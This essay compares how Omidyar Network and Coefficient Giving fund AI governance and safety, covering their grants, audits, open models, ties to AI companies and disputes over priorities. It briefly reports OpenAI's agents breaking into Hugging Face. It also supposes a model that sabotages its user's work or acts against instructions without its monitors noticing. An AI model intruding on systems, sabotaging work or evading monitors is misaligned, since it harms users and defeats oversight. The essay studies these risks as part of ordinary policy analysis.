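Omidyar Network published *Bending Generative AI's Trajectory Toward a Responsible Tech Future* in September 2023, three months after Drinkwater announced her fund. The paper has no named author and she is not known to have contributed to it, but it draws on programmes from her time at Omidyar Network, including those on worker power, open source, and trust and safety.

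It sets out three principles. "Inclusive participation and connection" means that people with varied experience should help to design, deploy and monitor AI, so that companies, governments or the wealthy do not decide alone. This is close to Drinkwater's complaint in 2018 that too few people controlled technology. "Augmented human capability" means that AI should help people do more without replacing their jobs or judgment wholesale, and that workers should share the gains. "Regulation and innovation" means that good rules can encourage progress, and that governments should act before harms become widespread, as they did with nuclear technology and biomedicine.

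Under the last principle the paper calls for accountability mechanisms (arrangements that let outsiders inspect, contest or penalise what a company does) and for public alternatives to the dominant companies' products. It does not explain how any of them would work in practice, but the hiring model from the previous section, which shortlisted women at half the rate of men, can illustrate them:

- **Audits and impact assessments** would let an outsider run the engineer's test, so the result would no longer depend on her manager's willingness to listen.
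- **Liability** would make the company pay for harm. If a biased release carries a 10% chance of a $5 million judgment, its expected cost is $500,000, and delaying the release for a $50,000 repair becomes the cheaper choice.
- **Redress** would give a rejected applicant a way to challenge the result and get a fresh decision.
- **Public options** would give employers a publicly run or funded system to switch to if the company refused to improve its product.
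- **Open-source infrastructure** would let researchers inspect shared tools and let competitors build on them without the company's permission.

Omidyar Network promised to fund new assessment and audit methods, and to support people building public options and open-source infrastructure. A private funder cannot create liability or a legal right of redress, so on those issues it could only support people pressing for legislation.

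Another objection to auditing large language models came from developers, who said it was too hard to share how their models make decisions. Kubzansky called this "not credible" in his 2023 essay and pointed to EDGAR, the US system through which companies file financial reports that anyone can download. EDGAR shows that companies can disclose information on a large scale if the law requires it. But accountants broadly agree on what counts as profit, whereas a developer can hand over an entire model without anyone being able to explain why it gave a particular answer. An auditor can still measure what the model does. That is enough to find the bias in the hiring example, but it may miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

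The paper also called for global agreements on norms and codes. Omidyar Network helped fund the Center for the Advancement of Trustworthy AI, a project to develop models of global governance. Anamitra Deb and co-author Harris proposed an interim international AI institution.

### Where the money went

In December 2023 Omidyar Network (2023) announced an initial $30 million for generative AI. It did not say how much each recipient would get, but it did describe their work:

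| Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Humane Intelligence | Auditing AI systems and running exercises in which the public looks for their flaws |
| Collective Intelligence Project | "Alignment Assemblies" that bring more people into decisions about AI |
| AI Now | Policy research on oversight and the concentration of power |
| Economic Security Project Action, with the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator | Proposals for governing AI, including public options |
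| AFL-CIO Technology Institute | Bringing workers' experience to legislators and into the design of AI tools |
| Private venture capital funds | Companies using generative AI in medical diagnosis, chip design, electric car batteries and analytics for smaller businesses |

Omidyar Network listed the venture funds under promoting competition and alternatives, which is odd because a startup that designs chips with generative AI may rent its model from one of the dominant companies and so add to that company's revenue. Kubzansky had criticised the venture capital model that same year. It is hard to see how backing these funds limits anyone's power, though a funder that makes both grants and investments can defend the choice as a way to put AI to good use.

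Omidyar Network later joined Humanity AI, a much larger effort that plans to spend $500 million over five years. The coalition's ten founding funders include the Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla foundations. In September 2026, it opened a $10 million call for projects led by workers, students, artists and other affected communities. The coalition says it wants communities "setting the agenda, not just informing it" (Humanity AI, *Open Call for Proposals*, 2026). Projects can help govern AI, build it on communities' own terms or challenge its use. Applications closed on 21 October, so it is too early to judge what the projects will achieve.

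Michele Jawando, who co-chairs the coalition, succeeded Kubzansky as chief executive of Omidyar Network in spring 2026. She had joined in 2021 and become president in 2025. Kubzansky left to build a new organization that will shape AI investment for the public good, according to Omidyar Network (2026).

In March Jawando told the Associated Press that a handful of companies should not set the limits on AI, and that the country lacked "a public governance framework". She planned to work with state legislatures and to keep supporting advocates of regulation despite President Trump's executive order against state AI rules. She also wanted to identify models for responsible data centres that take account of carbon emissions and local opinion. (The Associated Press discloses that Omidyar Network helps pay for its coverage of AI.)

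The clearest result in that account is a New York law that requires fashion workers' consent before anyone creates a digital replica of them. The Model Alliance, a non-profit that Omidyar Network works with, championed it. The law gives these workers an enforceable right over AI, which is more than most toolkits or assemblies achieve. It is unclear how much Omidyar Network contributed.

Progress on the broader agenda has been slow. After the November midterm elections, *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (Marwick, 2026) argued for prioritizing comprehensive privacy legislation, better-equipped regulators and data access for researchers. Omidyar Network had asked for the first two in "Unchecked Power" almost seven years earlier.

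### The two-to-three-year window

The 2023 paper said that "by most accounts" society had two to three years before models became too sophisticated, and too embedded in daily life, to "track, manage, audit, or inspect". It cited no source for this estimate. Counting from September 2023, that period ended between September 2025 and September 2026.

The forecast was wrong if taken literally, since in the summer of 2026 METR was still able to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Wide adoption has not made rules impossible either. Millions of people were already using AI when the EU's requirements for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025 and California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026.

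But the forecast was right about the direction. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models were becoming harder to oversee. Even when an audit is possible, it can be less informative than the same audit would have been three years earlier.

The paper also treated the sophistication of models as the main obstacle to auditing them, but permission from the companies matters at least as much. METR could investigate because OpenAI asked it to. A legislature cannot make a model easier to understand, but it can at any time require companies to admit auditors. A funder that believed it was too late for audits might give up on them when a law on access would still help.

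The deadline was also a poor fit for the organisation's own methods. The Google search case took longer to produce a remedy than the deadline allowed, and coalitions of workers and communities rarely form quickly. If Omidyar Network had fully accepted the estimate, it would have had reason to put most of its money into audit methods and immediate legislation. Instead it spread its grants across several kinds of work, some of which could produce results only much later.

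### Money and open models

The most obvious objection to this approach is that philanthropy cannot match the companies' resources. Kubzansky estimated the five biggest technology firms' lobbying spending at roughly $69 million a year in 2023, so the $30 million portfolio would have paid for about five months of it. He later conceded to the Associated Press that philanthropy would always be outspent and was not known for good coordination. In response, he pointed to Humanity AI and to Jawando's success in recruiting funders that had done little on AI before.

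Humanity AI's budget averages $100 million a year, which exceeds that lobbying figure. But much of it will go to education and the arts, and US law restricts foundation funding for lobbying. The industry also spends heavily on elections. Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry.

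A funder does not need to match the companies' spending if it can persuade someone with legal power to act. The roadmaps cost very little compared with Google's legal budget, but the Department of Justice could demand internal documents and ask a judge for remedies. Voters also have power. Marwick described midterm winners who had campaigned against Big Tech, and reported that ballot measures to curb data centres passed overwhelmingly. Many other issues helped decide those elections, so they are weak evidence about AI policy, but they show that the industry can lose despite its money.

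AI companies are also becoming philanthropists. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. The OpenAI Foundation announced $50 million for 163 non-profits in *Supporting Communities* (2026), after setting up a fund of the same size in 2025. The grants are unrestricted, and recipients need not use OpenAI's products, but "Unchecked Power" warned in 2020 that non-profits that take money from technology companies may soften their criticism. Omidyar Network's money also comes from a technology fortune, but it no longer depends on the success of an AI company, so its grants may matter most to groups that want to criticise AI companies.

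Supporting open-source AI raises a different problem, because a developer that publishes a model loses control over who uses it. Kubzansky acknowledged in 2023 that a "bad actor" could use open code to do harm. He also cited a report by Demos, a think tank his organisation funded, which argued that openness brings more scrutiny, so fewer security flaws are overlooked.

That reply works better for ordinary software than for AI models. When someone finds a flaw in open software, its maintainers can publish a fix that protects everyone who installs it. If someone finds that an open model can help make a weapon, the developer cannot recall the copies already downloaded, and users can remove the model's safeguards with further training. The 2023 paper lists bioweapons among the harms to prevent and open-source infrastructure among the things to fund, but does not discuss how these aims might conflict.

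The risk depends on what the money pays for. Open tools for auditing models and school projects that use models anyone can already download add little danger, so Humanity AI's preference for open models in its community grants is easy to defend. Paying to develop and release a new model with dangerous abilities would be much harder to justify. Drinkwater named Hugging Face, where developers share open models, as an example of the kind of product she likes to back, but she is not known to have said whether any model should stay closed.

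## How this approach differs from that of safety-focused funders

Drinkwater does not appear to have compared her approach with that of safety-focused funders, so this comparison relies on published positions and grants. Some of the evidence for her approach comes from Omidyar Network after she left. The main example of a safety-focused funder is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

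Like Omidyar Network, Coefficient spends a fortune made in technology. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. But the two organisations choose what to fund in very different ways.

### How Coefficient chooses causes

Drinkwater started with an industry she knew and asked what was wrong with it. Coefficient compares unrelated problems, such as malaria, factory farming and AI, before it commits money to any of them. Coefficient Giving (2025) listed three criteria when it announced its new name:

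- **Importance:** how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply.
- **Neglectedness:** how little philanthropic money it already attracts, since a dollar tends to go further where few others give.
- **Tractability:** how much additional progress philanthropic money could bring.

An extreme risk can score highly on importance even if it is unlikely. Imagine two projects that cost the same. One would certainly stop a faulty algorithm from cutting off welfare payments to 10,000 people. The other would reduce the chance of a pandemic that kills a billion people by one in 10,000, which saves 100,000 lives on average. A funder that compares averages will choose the pandemic project. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, gave a similar reason for its early interest in AI: "It's a low probability,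 but a really big outcome."

The weakness is that nobody can measure how much the pandemic project reduces the risk. If it reduces the chance by only one in 100 million, it saves ten lives on average and the welfare project looks better. Coefficient concedes that formal calculations are less useful for catastrophic risks, so it relies more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparisons. It gets better feedback on lead poisoning than on AI risk, which has no equivalent of a blood test. After Bangladesh acted against lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%.

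When Coefficient began funding AI safety in 2015, very few philanthropists took the subject seriously. It also thought the market would not fill the gap, because companies are rewarded quickly for advancing AI, while the risks are uncertain and distant, and fall on other people.

The field lacked researchers, so early grants paid for training and small research centres. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now trains around 100 at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Coefficient also funds governance research to build expertise. Berger told Smith that philanthropy can do this before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators might later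 hire the people it supported.

### What it spends

Coefficient's grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. With security and the training of new researchers included, the total went from $168 million to $351 million. Berger warned in March 2026 that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by September the organisation expected to commit over $1 billion, as Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported. It had committed $352 million in August alone. Its recent grants include:

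| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | A new organisation for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend |
| Redwood Research | More than $70 million over two years | Technical research, including ways to control AI that may be untrustworthy |
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | Public data on AI progress, and new work on the economics of AI |
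| An institute founded by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman | $10 million at first | Encouraging top mathematicians to work on AI safety |

The Resolution grant alone is more than five times the $30 million that Omidyar Network announced for generative AI in 2023. Governance institutes have received smaller sums. Open Philanthropy listed ten grants to the Centre for the Governance of AI up to February 2025, totaling about $13 million. Most of that was general support, which lets the institute decide how to spend the money.

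### Harms, people and recipients

Drinkwater discussed harms that were already happening, such as biased algorithms and surveillance. Coefficient prioritizes harms that could be far larger but mostly have not happened, such as engineered pandemics and loss of control over AI.

The funder also helps people alive today. Reid's announcement brought its commitments to the global health programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell to $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028. But this breadth makes it harder for a project on AI bias to win funding, because the project has to compete with bed nets on reducing present suffering and with pandemic prevention on averting the worst possible outcome. It may well lose both comparisons. Drinkwater's programme didn't have to make them because it focused on the technology industry.

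The two also disagree about who should bring about change. Drinkwater came to rely on organised workers, unconventional founders and regulators, whereas Coefficient mostly funds researchers and policy specialists. Berger thinks philanthropy is well suited to causes that have a strong ethical argument but would not win a majority vote. Humanity AI, the coalition Omidyar Network later joined, wants affected communities to define the goals, which means accepting that they may not prioritise extreme risk.

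Drinkwater wanted employees of AI companies to push back at work, with support from a union or a group such as Coworker. Coefficient, by contrast, thinks many staff at leading AI companies could achieve more by starting their own projects, and it launched Project Tailwind to find and fund founders. An engineer who leaves gains independence but loses access to the company's models and the ability to refuse work there.

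These preferences affect who gets grants. Omidyar Network's 2023 recipients included a trade union institute and a group that brings the public into decisions about AI. After Timnit Gebru left Google, her new research institute raised $3.7 million in initial funding from Ford, MacArthur and three other foundations, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023). Open Philanthropy, by contrast, provided most of the support for the Center for AI Safety, which had warned that AI could cause human extinction.

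### Ties to AI companies

Coefficient's closest ties are to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Coefficient is likely to advise some of the new donors. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes these connections and discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder. Berger told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

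Before Anthropic went public, Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI was coming to depend on the value of AI companies. If their shares collapse, the groups that check them may lose donations. A donor who still holds shares could also lose money when a grantee publishes a damaging finding.

Coefficient has dealt with part of this problem. In October 2026 it said it would donate any equity from its investments in AI and biosecurity companies to a malaria charity, to keep its policy work independent (Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026)). The policy does not cover everything Coefficient's donors own. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz's wealth depends heavily on AI, though he gives no figures.

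Grantees also set their own rules about whose money they accept. METR, which investigated OpenAI's agents, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI accepts it from large AI companies.

Omidyar Network also has a financial tie to an AI company. In early 2024, after Drinkwater had left, it bought just under 50,000 Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Omidyar Network (2024) praised Anthropic's governance and hoped that investors who shared its mission would help protect the company's commitment to safety. It paid $1.5 million, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. Together with the shares bought by the Ford and Nathan Cummings foundations, the purchase was less than 1% of an $884 million sale. A holding that small gives almost no influence, but it clearly shows the conflict of interest that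 can arise when a funder makes both grants and investments.

### Open models

Omidyar Network promised in 2023 to support open-source infrastructure, and Humanity AI favours open models in its community grants. I found no comparable policy from Coefficient, but its concern about engineered pandemics gives it a reason to be cautious about open releases, which nobody can reverse. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a Coefficient grantee, argued in 2023 that some future models might be too risky to release openly, though their paper doesn't establish Coefficient's own policy.

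Safety researchers also need open models. Without them, an outsider who wants to study how a model works internally must ask the company that owns it for access. The two funders are therefore likely to disagree about the most capable models, but neither should object to a grant for research on a model that is already public.

### A hypothetical audit

Suppose a new non-profit asks both funders for $3 million to audit AI models for two years. The funders' responses are inferences from their published priorities.

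Omidyar Network would probably see the audit as a check on corporate power that does not depend on a manager's goodwill. It would ask the group to measure error rates for different groups of people and count the faults the companies fixed. It would also want to know whether people harmed by such systems helped choose the tests.

Coefficient would probably see the audit as protection against a disaster that competing companies have too little reason to prevent. It would ask whether a model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, or could act against instructions without its monitors noticing. It would also ask whether a bad result would delay a release, and whether a government institute would do the same work anyway.

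Coefficient and Omidyar Network could fund the same group at first, but they would soon disagree about methods. In the earlier hiring example, data on 1,000 applicants was enough to reveal the bias. If a model instead sabotaged its user's work once in every 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 random tasks would miss the sabotage about 90% of the time, and the auditors would need roughly 300,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Coefficient would therefore have good reason to pay for research into the model's internal workings, while Omidyar Network might prefer to spend the money on auditing systems that already reject job applicants.

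They might also disagree about whether reports on AI models should be public. A public report on a hiring model helps applicants, regulators and rival developers, but a public account of how a model helped to design a pathogen could help an attacker. Coefficient might therefore accept a report that only the company and the government could read. Such a report would be much less useful to a funder that wants companies to answer to the public.

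If the group could afford only one audit in its second year, Omidyar Network would probably want it to audit hiring software used by thousands of employers, while Coefficient would probably prefer an unreleased model from a leading AI company.

### The dispute over priorities

Critics say that attention to extreme risk draws money and political effort away from people AI is already harming. In *How Philanthropy Can Use the "AI Moment" to Build More Just Futures*, Johnson and Shevin (2025) argue for starting with affected communities, though they do not single out safety-focused funders. They describe a plan in Minnesota to predict which children might come into contact with law enforcement. The Twin Cities Innovation Alliance, a community organisation, opposed it with evidence from hundreds of listening sessions with parents and students. Officials dropped the model and set up a board to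 give affected people a say in future decisions. Johnson and Shevin complain that funders then showed little interest in helping others use the same methods.

It is hard to show that safety-focused funders diverted money from such work. Gebru's institute found other backers, and if Coefficient stopped funding AI work, it would probably apply its criteria and give the money to global health or animal welfare.

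Policy attention is scarcer, because a legislature can pass only so many bills. But Campos and Schiff found in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that AI ethics had been unusually successful in attracting it, and that government documents on AI strategy commonly devoted large sections to ethics. Attention to extreme risk may still have displaced present harms from particular bills, but it has not removed them from the agenda.

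Critics also argue that safety rules can favour large firms. A compulsory $5 million test would be a minor expense for a leading AI company but could stop a university or a cooperative from releasing a model. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small developers, as California's frontier AI law does.

Coefficient's ties to Anthropic add to the suspicion. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of serving Anthropic's interests by refusing to fund her organisation. The refusal alone does not prove her charge, since Coefficient says it turns down many good proposals.

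Safety-focused funders reply that catastrophic risks are neglected and could be irreversible. Nobody can undo a pandemic, whereas a company can compensate an applicant it wrongly rejected. This is a good reason to act before the evidence is complete, but it does not settle how much to spend. Campos and Schiff note that researchers cannot yet study some catastrophic events, which leaves funders with little feedback on their strategies. Present harms can also be permanent for the person who suffers them, as when a false match leads to years in prison.

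The claim that AI safety is neglected is weaker than it was in 2015. One funder now expects to commit over $1 billion in a year to AI safety and related work, while Humanity AI's open call for community projects offers $10 million. Coefficient could answer that the funding is still small compared with the danger, and it says the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. It has also admitted that it provides too large a share of AI safety funding. Transformer reported that Coefficient asked other donors in October 2025 to correct its blind spots.

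### Whether the two sides have moved closer

The two sides' policies already overlapped. Omidyar Network's 2023 paper mentions both bioweapons and bias, and Campos and Schiff list independent audits, privacy and job losses among the concerns both communities may share.

They have also worked together on liability. In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored a California bill, SB 1047, that would have let the state sue developers who broke its safety rules and caused serious harm. Another sponsor was the California branch of Economic Security Project Action, one of Omidyar Network's generative AI grantees. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

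Events in 2026 gave the two approaches more in common. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, loss of control became a present harm with an identifiable victim. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate, so a grantee chosen for its work on future risks was helping to hold a company to account. After the dismissals at OpenAI that autumn, safety researchers needed the kind of legal and financial help that Drinkwater's programme had wanted for whistleblowers.

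Coefficient has also begun to address the other side's concerns. In June 2026 it offered $10 million to $30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries (Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026)). The call covers risks as well as benefits and does not fund new AI tools. Even $30 million is only about 3% of what Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety and related work that year.

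There are fewer signs of movement in the other direction. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Grants* (2026) covers education, labour and the arts, with no category for extreme risk. The two sides have not come closer on who should set the agenda either, and money from Anthropic's listing may widen that gap. Transformer reported that nearly 30 of the company's employees registered for a single effective altruism conference in early 2026. Effective altruism, which urges donors to do the most good per dollar, also shaped Coefficient's method, so many of the new donors may favour the causes Coefficient already funds.
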